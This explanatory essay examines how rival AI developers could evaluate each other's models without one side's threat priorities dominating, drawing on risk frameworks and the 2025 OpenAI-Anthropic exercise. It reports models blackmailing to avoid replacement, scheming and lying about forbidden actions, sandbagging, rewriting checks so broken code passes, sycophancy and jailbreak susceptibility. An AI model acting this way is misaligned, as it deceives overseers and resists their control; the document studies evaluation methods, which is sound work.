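# How rival AI developers can evaluate each other's models without one side's threat priorities dominating

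## What it means for AI developers to test each other's models

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something harmful, or tends to. Companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, routinely evaluate their own models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also evaluated each other's. By September 2026, they had come close to a deal for more such testing, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

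Developers disagree about which harms matter most. Each has a risk taxonomy, which lists the harms it tracks and the level at which each becomes serious, and threat priorities, which are the weights it gives to each risk relative to the others. When one company picks the tests, sets the pass marks or reads the results, its priorities can determine that stage of the evaluation regardless of the other company's. This is called domination, and it can happen even if nobody cheats.

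### From a threat to a conclusion

An evaluation begins with a threat model, which describes who could be harmed, how, and what the AI model would contribute. Testers cannot wait for the harm itself, so they build a task that stands in for it. They run the model on the task many times because its output varies even when the instructions stay the same. A grader, either a person or a program, decides whether each output counts as a failure. Someone then compares the failure rate with a pass mark and draws a conclusion about the model.

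A test from late 2024 shows most of these steps. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, both government bodies, examined OpenAI's model o1 shortly before its release and described their methods in a technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). One threat they considered was that attackers would use a model to find and exploit software weaknesses. To test for this, the US institute used Cybench, a public collection of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions in which the contestant has to recover a hidden string of text, the "flag". Human teams had solved some of the puzzles in under ten minutes and needed many hours for others. The model worked inside a sealed-off computer with ordinary security tools and had ten attempts at each puzzle. An attempt ended when the model submitted the flag or had generated 100 messages without it. Grading was nearly mechanical because a flag is either right or wrong,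 though a solved puzzle is the bad outcome for safety. Government cybersecurity experts also read the transcripts and gave opinions on how realistic the puzzles were.

o1 solved 45% of the puzzles in at least one of its ten attempts, against 35% for the best of the comparison models. Averaged over single attempts, the figures were 35% and 30%. Both counts are legitimate. The first suits an attacker who can check cheaply whether an attempt worked and try again, the second an attacker with one chance. But suppose a developer had set its pass mark at 40%, an invented figure. o1 would have crossed the line on the first count and stayed below it on the second.

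The scores are also noisy. The institutes calculated a score's standard error as the standard deviation across the N tasks divided by √(N − 1), which is about eight percentage points for a score of 45% on 40 tasks. o1's ten-point lead is not much larger than that, but it looks more reliable because o1 solved every puzzle that any comparison model solved, plus three that none of them did.

The institutes did not set a pass mark. They told readers not to take the results as an indication that any model was safe or fit for release, and said that judging the size and likelihood of a risk required other information that they had not gathered. That was sensible for a measuring exercise, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a pass mark, and setting one requires a view about how much of a given risk is tolerable. Threat priorities are hard to hide at that point, but their effects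 are less visible at the start, when someone chooses to test for hacking and not for some other harm.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Cybench is a capability test, which measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. Much of the labour goes into getting that performance. The early version of o1 had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output, so staff at the institutes ran trial evaluations, read the results by hand, adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. They then ran the full set, worked on the remaining faults and ran everything again. Even so, they thought that a version of o1 better optimised for tools might score higher on many of the tests. A low score on a capability test may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

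A propensity test measures what a model tends to do in a given situation, without trying to elicit the most it can do. For example, suppose testers ask a model to repair a program until it passes a set of automatic checks that the model can edit. If the model cannot repair the program, it might report the failure or quietly rewrite the checks so that the broken program passes. The testers run the scenario 500 times and count the rewrites.

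The results of this kind of test depend heavily on the scenario. If the instructions could be read as permission to edit the checks, one developer's grader will record misconduct where another's records obedience, and the test has no objective marker to settle which is right. The significance of the count also depends on the product. Three rewrites of the checks in 500 runs may be trivial in a product that rarely encounters broken programs but alarming in one that encounters them all day.

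### Three arrangements

In a reciprocal evaluation, each developer runs its own tests on the other's models. The 2025 exercise took this form, with each company running its internal tests on models the other had already released, although OpenAI (2025) called it a "joint evaluation". In the stricter sense used here, a joint evaluation is one where the developers agree on a single set of tests, criteria and reporting rules before testing starts. AI developers have no established protocol for doing this.

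In a reciprocal evaluation, each side's priorities govern its own half, so readers get two sets of results that they cannot easily compare. A joint evaluation produces only one set of results, so if one side prevails in the negotiation, its priorities govern the whole evaluation.

The third arrangement is testing by an outside party, and the o1 exercise is an early example. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the two institutes' tests as "separate but complementary". Each institute ran its own tests, but both covered the same three domains (hacking, biology, and software and AI development) and helped each other with methods and interpretation.

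The choice of tasks affected how o1 ranked. It beat every comparison model on the US institute's puzzles but had no lead on the UK institute's 47 hacking challenges, 32 of which the institute's staff or partners had developed privately. At the "technical non-expert" level of those challenges, o1 solved 79%, against 90% for the best comparison model. At the harder "cybersecurity apprentice" level, the technical report gives both models 46%, while the public summary gives o1 36%. Results on software tasks also differed. o1 was within a point of the best comparison model on the US institute's machine-learning tasks but well behind, 50% to 67%, on the UK institute's software engineering tasks. The biology results can't be compared because the UK institute did not publish its findings. Two public bodies with no product to sell tested the same model for the same broad dangers and reached different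 rankings, so rival companies should expect at least as much divergence.

Government testing has since been uneven. The US institute has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics worry that political pressure could alter or mute its findings. The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, continues to test leading models. For a time, the US administration asked American developers not to give the institute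 models before release. The administration reversed that request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a Telegraph report.

Private auditors are supposed to take on part of the work. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. It commits each of them to an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether the company's internal controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In early December the companies agreed to hire those auditors by the end of the month, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Checking a company's controls is also narrower than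 testing its models against somebody else's list of harms.

An outside tester is not automatically neutral. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes a new profession of AI evaluators who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have also been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members rank catastrophe from advanced AI among the world's most pressing problems. Whether or not this criticism is fair, it is partly about threat priorities, and one developer might make the same complaint about another.

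### The rival as tester

President Trump told reporters that the companies in the accord were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). None of the commitments with dates attached involves one company testing another's models, though there is still a reasonable case for doing so.

A developer that repeatedly tests its own model will fix the failures it finds, so the model comes to do well on those tests and the developer learns less and less from them. A competitor brings tasks that nobody used to train the model, based on a different list of harms. Its staff have also seen their own models fail, so they have some idea where to look. OpenAI gave roughly this reason for the 2025 exercise, saying that it exposes each company's models to "new and challenging scenarios". There is some evidence that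 outside testers find problems, since OpenAI says its voluntary work with the US and UK institutes led to real improvements in the security of its products. But the institutes are not competitors, so this is better evidence for outside testing in general than for testing by rivals.

A developer that tests a rival's model has a stake in the result. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on AI safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) rightly called its "top competitors". A damaging finding about a competitor's model may bring the tester customers, but a company that expects its own models to be tested in return has a reason to go easy. Testers may also see trade secrets. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI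 had already sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because of this concern, and a competitor is the outsider they would least want to see their secrets.

Honest testers can bias a result too. A company that has worried about one risk for years will have its best tests for that risk and will have trained its own models to avoid it. If it uses those tests on a rival's model, the rival will probably look worse, and both the choice of tests and the result will seem natural to its testers. The software around the model can also bias results. The o1 testers cautioned that their agent software might suit some models better than others for reasons unrelated to ability. A developer has presumably built its in-house software around its own models.

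### Disputes between scientists and disputes between developers

Psychologists and neuroscientists have tried to solve a similar problem with adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree design a study together, often with a neutral third party. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did much to promote the practice. The two sides look for an experiment whose results they predict differently, then pre-register it by recording their predictions, methods and decision rules before they see any results. The third party may act as an arbiter, with agreed powers over the design, the data or the interpretation of the results.

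Rival AI developers resemble the scientists in an adversarial collaboration in that both sides are experts and neither would accept an experiment the other had designed alone. But the scientists mostly risk their reputations, and both sides want to publish, whereas a developer can lose sales and may prefer that nothing is published. Scientists with rival theories of memory also make conflicting predictions about what people will recall, and an experiment can produce evidence against one of the theories. Two developers may predict the same failure rate and disagree only about whether it matters. An experiment will not settle how much weight to give help with a biological weapon compared with a habit of flattering users. For that, the developers need a rule for dividing up the tests, or a bargain, and adversarial collaboration was not designed to provide either.

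A many-labs replication takes one study and has many laboratories repeat it under a shared protocol. Pooling the data gives a better estimate of the effect, and comparing the laboratories' results shows how much the effect depends on who ran the study. A joint evaluation would also need a shared protocol, which the o1 exercise, with its separate tests, did not have. Replication is in one respect easier for AI developers than for psychologists, because two companies can run the identical version of a model thousands of times, whereas people who have taken part in a study at one laboratory are no longer new to it at another.

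There are also usually only two developers, each with a commercial interest in the results. Among thirty laboratories, one careless or partisan team shows up as an outlier, but with two developers there is no majority to compare either one against. Models also change quickly. Psychologists who spend two years on a replication can assume that human memory will still work the same way at the end, but OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and o1 twelve weeks later, on 5 December. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under the same name, four months apart. The institutes that tested o1 warned that an updated version might give different findings. If developers negotiated a protocol for as long as scientists sometimes do, their customers would have stopped using the model by the time the evaluation was finished.

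## How developers' lists of risks differ

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a risk taxonomy. In each document, the company picks dangers, describes the capabilities that would make them serious, and ties safeguards to those capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first proposed policies of this kind, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. But the companies have applied this approach differently.

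### What each company tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, which triggers safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which also triggers them during development. OpenAI studies five other "Research Categories" without setting thresholds for them. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, and "sandbagging", where a model underperforms on a test, which hides what it can do. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

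Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026. The company was still applying the old thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for novel types. The other two cover the automation of research and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, meaning AI that might sabotage the people relying on it. Anthropic gives no general figure for what counts as "catastrophic" and writes that it wants the policy to stay focused on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most".

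Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and a combined domain for AI research and misalignment. Google sets "critical" levels for severe harm and, in two domains, lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. The April 2026 version was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

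| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Researched | No threshold | Tracked |
| Hacking | Tracked | No threshold | Tracked |
| Use of AI to manipulate people | Handled elsewhere | No threshold | Tracked (exploratory) |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
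| AI that undermines human control | Researched | Tracked | Tracked |

The table shows only whether a risk is on a company's list. Two companies can list the same risk but define it differently, or define it the same way but set different thresholds. Even if they agree on the definition and threshold, they may rank the risk differently against the others.

### A risk on one list only

Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical in any category. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's policy has no hacking threshold, so an evaluation built only from its four thresholds could have skipped the ability that OpenAI considered most dangerous in its own model. Anthropic may still address hacking elsewhere. It writes that its usage rules and its research on societal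 impacts address other important risks, and that it covers extra legal requirements in separate documents. But a partner that read only the main policy would not learn how much hacking ability Anthropic considers too much.

OpenAI and Google moved in opposite directions on manipulation within five months. The first version of OpenAI's framework had a persuasion category, which OpenAI removed in April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI argued that many of the challenges need society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not fit the new criteria. It said it would rely instead on rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

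The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that a need for action by society "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He pointed to the framework's first version, whose Critical threshold described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests. This is a good objection to the idea that persuasion could never cause severe harm, since a model with that ability could plausibly contribute to thousands of deaths. It is less effective against OpenAI's other criteria, because persuasion is hard to measure and its harms may build up slowly enough for people to respond. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion had failed.

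Google added harmful manipulation to its list of severe risks in September 2025. *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (Axios, 2025) reports the company's statement that it had developed a new suite of evaluations, including some with human participants. Google still labels the threshold exploratory, though in April 2026 it raised the security it recommends for models that cross it. Its reasoning overlaps with OpenAI's. Google notes that the harm would arrive relatively slowly and that social defences are viable. It takes this as a reason to avoid very costly security, but keeps the risk on its list. The two companies seem to disagree more about the purpose of a list of severe risks than about manipulation itself.

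That disagreement affects testing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about eleven pages on whether the model reached the manipulation threshold, compared with about five on the critical CBRN threshold and two on hacking. Page counts are weak evidence of priority, since a newer kind of test may need more explanation, but Google clearly assesses manipulation as part of its safety work on a model, while OpenAI prefers to monitor for it after release. To plan a joint evaluation, the two companies would first have to decide whether to test for manipulation at all.

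Anthropic's policy covers manipulation only as something the model itself might do. Anthropic suggests that evidence that an AI system won't commit sabotage could include showing that it lacks the propensity to deceive or manipulate users. Google's threshold concerns people who misuse a persuasive model. A model could be very good at writing propaganda on request but never try to manipulate its own user, so passing one company's test would be little evidence about the risk that concerns the other.

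### The same risk, defined differently

Google and Anthropic both have a threshold for misalignment, but Google's depends on the model's abilities, while Anthropic's also depends on how people use the model. Google's applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Anthropic's covers AI systems with a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge, but only where people rely on them heavily and give them extensive access to sensitive assets.

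The same model could therefore be over Anthropic's threshold at a company that lets it write and review most of the code, and under it at a company that uses it to draft letters. A rival can test a model for stealth by giving it tasks, but those tasks won't reveal how much access the model has at the company that built it. Results from Google's kind of test would cover only part of what Anthropic's definition requires, and the developer would have to provide the remaining facts.

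OpenAI has no single category for this risk, as Anthropic does. It divides the risk among several research categories, including sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and the ability to survive and replicate without human help. If a model reaches High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI may also require a report on safeguards against misalignment. Together, these provisions cover most of what Anthropic's category covers.

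### The same risk, with different thresholds

All three companies worry that AI will speed up AI research so much that safety work cannot keep pace. They describe this danger in similar terms but set very different thresholds for it.

Anthropic's threshold is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if AI systems normally improved ninefold a year (from three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient), they would instead improve 81-fold (9 × 9). OpenAI's Critical threshold is a fivefold acceleration, sustained for several months, in which an improvement equal to a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google does not quantify its corresponding level, which requires progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical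 rates".

If, for example, progress at a company sped up to three times its former rate, it would exceed Anthropic's threshold but, on this measure, fall below OpenAI's. Google's wording could be read either way.

The companies also have thresholds for full automation. A "superhuman research-scientist agent" meets OpenAI's Critical level, whatever the pace of progress. Anthropic asks whether models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. Google asks whether a model could do the work of any of its teams focused on improving AI capabilities at roughly the same cost. A model that could replace all these staff at three times the cost would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's.

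Anthropic's rule also counts expected progress. On 10 November 2026, the company disclosed that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, "though this assessment is uncertain". Google's acceleration level applies to a model that "has been used" to accelerate progress, so a forecast would not be enough. In October, Google reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its own AI research. Comparing the two announcements therefore means comparing different rules as well as different companies.

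When only the threshold differs, the companies can share a test, because each can compare the same result with its own threshold. But a rival could not measure this risk just by testing the model. Google plans to use both test results and information about its own research progress, which a rival would have to get from Google.

### The same risk, ranked differently

None of the three documents gives numerical weights to the risks, and no two thresholds match exactly, so there is no pure example of companies that differ only in how they rank the risks. The safeguards attached to each risk are indirect evidence of each company's ranking.

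Google recommends its strictest security for AI research capabilities. Using a scale from RAND, a research organisation, it recommends level 2+ for models that cross its critical thresholds for CBRN weapons, hacking or manipulation, level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research, and level 4 for models that can automate it. Of the three categories OpenAI tracks, self-improvement has the lightest requirements at the High level. It triggers security controls, while biological weapons and hacking also trigger safeguards against misuse. At the Critical level, OpenAI's guideline for all three is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

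Safeguards are an imperfect guide to priorities. Google explains that the people who would gain most from help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be capable of the most sophisticated thefts, so a lower security level for CBRN does not show that Google fears those weapons less. Two developers who want to compare how they rank risks will have to ask each other directly. One possible method, which does not come from the frameworks, is for each to divide the same number of tests among the risks before seeing the other's answer.

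### How to map one list onto another

Category names are a poor guide to whether two companies mean the same thing. The companies could instead compare their thresholds by breaking each one into four parts: who acts, what they do, what harm follows and how severe it is. They would then match the parts and record any that have no match. This is a proposal inferred from how the documents are written, not an established procedure between AI developers.

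The lower thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are a good example because all three companies have one. They also show that the comparison needs a fifth part, the baseline. Each company wants to know how much a model adds to what people could do without it, and the answer depends on which other tools the company assumes those people have.

| Part | OpenAI: High | Anthropic: non-novel weapons | Google: CBRN uplift level 1 |
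|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Action | Create | Create or obtain, and deploy | Develop, prepare or carry out |
| Harm | Known biological or chemical threats | Chemical or biological weapons | CBRN threats |
| Severity | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | "Severe scale" |
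| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | None stated | No generative AI |

OpenAI and Anthropic define the actor by skill, while Google defines the actor by resources. A rich group with no biologists fits OpenAI and Anthropic's description better than Google's, while a trained virologist working alone with little money fits Google's better. Someone with an undergraduate science degree and a small budget fits both descriptions, so the companies could agree on that actor.

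The actions differ less than they seem to. OpenAI's threshold stops at creating the weapon, but its evaluations cover five stages, from the initial idea to release. A test of the whole process would therefore suit all three companies, as long as they score each stage separately.

The choice of baseline can change an experiment's result. If the comparison group can use an AI model from 2023, the new model will seem to add less than if the group has only a search engine. Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 as an example of the baseline for its novel-weapons threshold, so a study designed for that threshold could understate the uplift that OpenAI and Google want to measure. A comparison group without generative AI would fit Google's definition and come close to OpenAI's.

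The companies would now have the outline of a shared test, but they would still have to agree on a severity figure, because neither Anthropic nor Google includes one in the threshold itself. A scenario that could kill thousands of people would meet OpenAI's definition, and Anthropic and Google would be unlikely to call it minor.

Some entries have no match or only a partial one:

- Google includes nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI researches them, and Anthropic has no threshold for them, although it used the wider CBRN category in 2025.
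- Google has a lower level for attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm.
- OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, could make a biological threat without human intervention. There is no human actor to match with anyone else's.
- Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold concerns a well-funded team that uses a model in place of one of a few hundred leading specialists. OpenAI's Critical level also covers novel threats, but the person receiving help is already an expert.

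Risks that only one company lists are the most likely to be dropped from a joint evaluation, because no other company has a reason to defend them. Each of these risks needs either its own test or a recorded decision not to run one. The companies need to negotiate separately how many tests each side should get.

The result also depends on which company's list comes first. If the companies start with Anthropic's four thresholds and look for a match for each on OpenAI's list, hacking never comes up. If they start with OpenAI's tracked categories, misalignment comes up only in passing. They should compare the lists in both directions and combine the unmatched risks. They should also record which versions they used, because the lists change quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026 and revised the novel-weapons threshold in one of them (Anthropic,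 2026).

### Whether a common list would be enough

Developers may have less need to map their private lists onto one another because regulators have already written a common one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) uses the same four in the governance framework it published in May to explain how it meets the code and a California law. Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon has a chapter on each of them.

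The common list solves part of the problem. It puts manipulation back in an OpenAI document, a year after OpenAI dropped it from its own framework, so a partner can point to the entry and ask what OpenAI does about it. But OpenAI and Google still don't agree on how to evaluate manipulation. Google has a threshold and tests models against it. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory, sets no tiers for manipulation, and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

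Shared headings can also hide differences. OpenAI's governance framework includes self-improvement under "loss of control", and Google's chapter of the same name includes the acceleration of AI research, but Anthropic's policy has separate thresholds for misalignment and automated research. A single score for loss of control could combine results that Anthropic would want to see separately.

OpenAI's two frameworks offer limited evidence of how much a common list of risks changes. The governance framework counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework sets a far higher bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet the governance framework's middle tier for CBRN weapons repeats the older framework's High threshold almost word for word, and its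 top tier repeats the Critical one. OpenAI changed the headings and the stated severity but kept its descriptions of the capabilities that the tests measure.

Companies also still use their own lists to guide decisions. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and Anthropic keeps its scaling policy separate from its legal compliance documents. Developers could sensibly use the EU's four risks as the first column of a mapping, which would at least prompt Anthropic to consider hacking and OpenAI to consider manipulation. They would still need to fill in the actors, actions, severity and baselines themselves.

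## When one side's priorities dominate an evaluation

When two developers with different lists of risks plan an evaluation together, each will lose some arguments, even if the process is fair. The process is unfair when one side could not have won, whatever its priorities were. Telling these cases apart requires an exact definition of domination. The definition used here is new, and AI developers have not adopted it.

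When companies A and B evaluate each other's models, A dominates a stage of the evaluation, such as choosing the tests, if the outcome would have been the same for any threat priorities B could plausibly have had, but could have been different if A's priorities had been different. If a regulator supplies the tests, neither company dominates that stage, because the outcome doesn't depend on either company's priorities.

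To check whether A's priorities dominate, evaluators can imagine that B worries about something quite different while A's priorities stay the same, and ask whether anything in the evaluation would change. They can then swap the companies and ask again.

One company can dominate an evaluation even when both vote on the tests. One way to check for this is to see whether changing either company's votes could change which tests are chosen. Suppose A and B vote on each of 20 proposed tests, and A breaks ties. A gets its way whether or not B agrees, so B could reverse all 20 of its votes without changing the list. If each test instead needs both companies' consent, B's votes matter and neither company dominates. But each can then block the tests for whatever the other fears most, so passing the check is only a minimum requirement.

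The partners could run the check on paper, since nobody can change a company's real priorities just to test a protocol. Before signing, each would write a second set of preferences as if it ranked the risks differently, and they would apply the draft rules to both sets. This procedure follows from the definition but has no track record among AI developers.

One side's priorities can shape an evaluation at five stages: choosing the tests, constructing them, setting pass marks, interpreting the results and publishing them. The partners would need to check every stage, because control of a later stage can undo a fair split at an earlier one. If developers A and B choose ten tests each but A sets every pass mark, A can make the marks on B's tests so lenient that any model passes. If A can also block publication, nothing B contributes to the evaluation reaches readers without A's consent.

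### Home advantage, and being right

One company dominates an evaluation when its priorities determine what is tested. A company can also gain an edge without dominating, by building a test around its own models. The effect on the results is called home advantage. Suppose companies A and B each contribute half the tests, and A's software gives instructions in a format that A's models know from training. A's models will probably do better on A's half, even though B had an equal say in choosing the tests.

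A developer's tests can be biased against its own model. Developers often build tests by attacking their own models and keeping the attacks that work. Suppose developer A's model and developer B's model are each vulnerable to 100 of 1,000 possible prompts, and the two sets overlap only as much as chance would produce. Testers attack A's model, keep the 100 prompts that succeed and run them on B's model. A's model fails all 100, while B's fails about ten. These numbers are invented, and real models share many weaknesses, but the test will still be biased against A's model unless A has since fixed it.

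In a separate study, Anthropic placed 16 models in fictional situations where blackmail could save them from replacement. Among the five models in a chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate, at 96%, compared with 95% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

One side may also prevail because it is right. If A shows B good evidence that a threat is serious and B agrees to test for it, A has not dominated the evaluation, provided that B could have kept the test out if it had not been persuaded. A test that A imposes on B may also uncover a real danger. But if B had no way to affect the choice, outsiders cannot learn from B's silence whether A's judgment was sound.

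### The 2025 exercise

The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in June and July 2025 are the best available case for applying these distinctions, because both companies described their methods and admitted many of the flaws. Anthropic's results below come from an unofficial summary of its report.

| | OpenAI's half | Anthropic's half |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models tested | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
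| Main subjects | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, hallucination, scheming | Help with misuse, sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, sabotage |
| Main methods | Prepared prompts and scenarios, usually with automatic scoring | Automated conversations, hand-built scenarios, open-ended investigations |

Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, such as filters, so that these would not interrupt the tests. OpenAI tested the Claude models through the public interface. In most tests it left on their reasoning mode, which lets a model work through a problem before answering, and it repeated some tests with reasoning off. For comparison, it also reported scores for four of its own models.

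OpenAI's tests of conflicting instructions measured whether a model follows the instructions of the business that deploys it when a user tries to persuade it to ignore them. In one set, which required the model to keep a password secret, o3 and both Claude models scored a perfect 1.000. In longer conversations designed to wear down the model's resistance, the Claude models slightly outperformed o3 and beat OpenAI's other models by a wider margin.

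Jailbreaks are attempts to get a model to give help that its developer has forbidden. OpenAI took 60 forbidden requests and disguised each in roughly 20 ways, for about 1,200 attempts. The Claude models scored somewhat below o3 and o4-mini, though OpenAI attributed most of the gap to errors by its automatic grader. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly easier to jailbreak.

In the hallucination tests, models answered factual questions without being able to look anything up. The Claude models made few false statements about real people but refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in these tests. On the questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but also more false ones.

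The scheming tests checked whether models would take a forbidden action or lie about it afterwards. OpenAI had designed 13 scenarios with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, and ran each one 100 times per model. Average rates were below 25% for every model, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off, and o4-mini did about as badly.

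Anthropic used versions of Claude to hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models. It also ran 50 investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long, in which an automated investigator chose what to probe. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped simulated users plan serious crimes much more readily than o3 or the Claude models did, often after only a direct request. o3 scored better than Anthropic's Opus 4 on most measures of alignment.

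All the models sometimes flattered users or endorsed their delusions, and the most worrying cases came mainly from Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. All of them also used blackmail at least occasionally when a scenario gave them a strong motive and a clear opportunity. o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*. Anthropic had designed those scenarios with Claude's known tendencies in mind, so the low rates for OpenAI's models may partly reflect scenarios that were poorly suited to them.

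Overall, Anthropic was "not acutely concerned" about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control with any of the models. It was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from its half of the evaluation because it had made few adjustments to its internal tests, knew its own models much better than Anthropic's, and had chosen situations more difficult than ordinary use.

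### Who controlled what

The companies chose no tests together, so each company's priorities dominated its own half of the exercise, but neither's dominated the whole. If Anthropic had cared only about hacking, OpenAI would presumably still have given the Claude models the same tests for jailbreaks, hallucination and the rest. Likewise, Anthropic would presumably have kept its own tests if OpenAI had cared only about hacking. In either case, the exercise as a whole would have looked quite different because half of it would have changed. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* accurately describes the exercise as "simultaneous alignment assessments".

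This arrangement protected unusual tests. OpenAI wrote that it found some of Anthropic's scenarios, including those on whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", valuable because they went beyond the areas it prioritised internally. If each test had required both companies' approval, these might have been the first to be cut. Hallucination tests made up a large part of OpenAI's half and were absent from Anthropic's.

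The evaluation also left gaps that threat priorities don't easily explain. Neither half measured how much a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, although both companies track that risk. OpenAI said it was exploring what models tend to do, not attempting full threat modelling, and it used the tools it already had. A company's half of a reciprocal evaluation may therefore reflect which tests it had ready as much as which harms it fears.

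Each developer's control over its half of the exercise did not make its findings wrong. Anthropic alone decided how to test for cooperation with misuse, and OpenAI's models did badly, but OpenAI still wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic had identified "generally align with our own active research priorities". OpenAI's agreement is better evidence that the tests measured something important than Anthropic's decision to run them.

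#### Construction

The companies' habits shaped the tests in ways that had little to do with any considered view of risk. For the conversations about conflicting instructions, human testers had worked with particular OpenAI models and found sequences of messages that made them fail. OpenAI then replayed the same messages to the other models, including Claude, without adapting them to the replies as a live tester would have. OpenAI acknowledged that Claude's good scores were to be expected, and that the other models might have weaknesses that these conversations didn't test.

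Similarly, OpenAI developed almost all of the scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, including o3-mini. Yet it found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall. The bias may have been small, or it may have hidden a lead that OpenAI's models would have had on scenarios not aimed at their weaknesses. The results cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody built a matching set of scenarios against Claude.

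OpenAI had to leave some tests out of its comparison of how well models keep secrets because they relied on a feature of its own models that Claude had no equivalent for. This feature, the "developer message", carries instructions from the business that builds a product on the model. It is separate from the system message, which sets the model's overall instructions.

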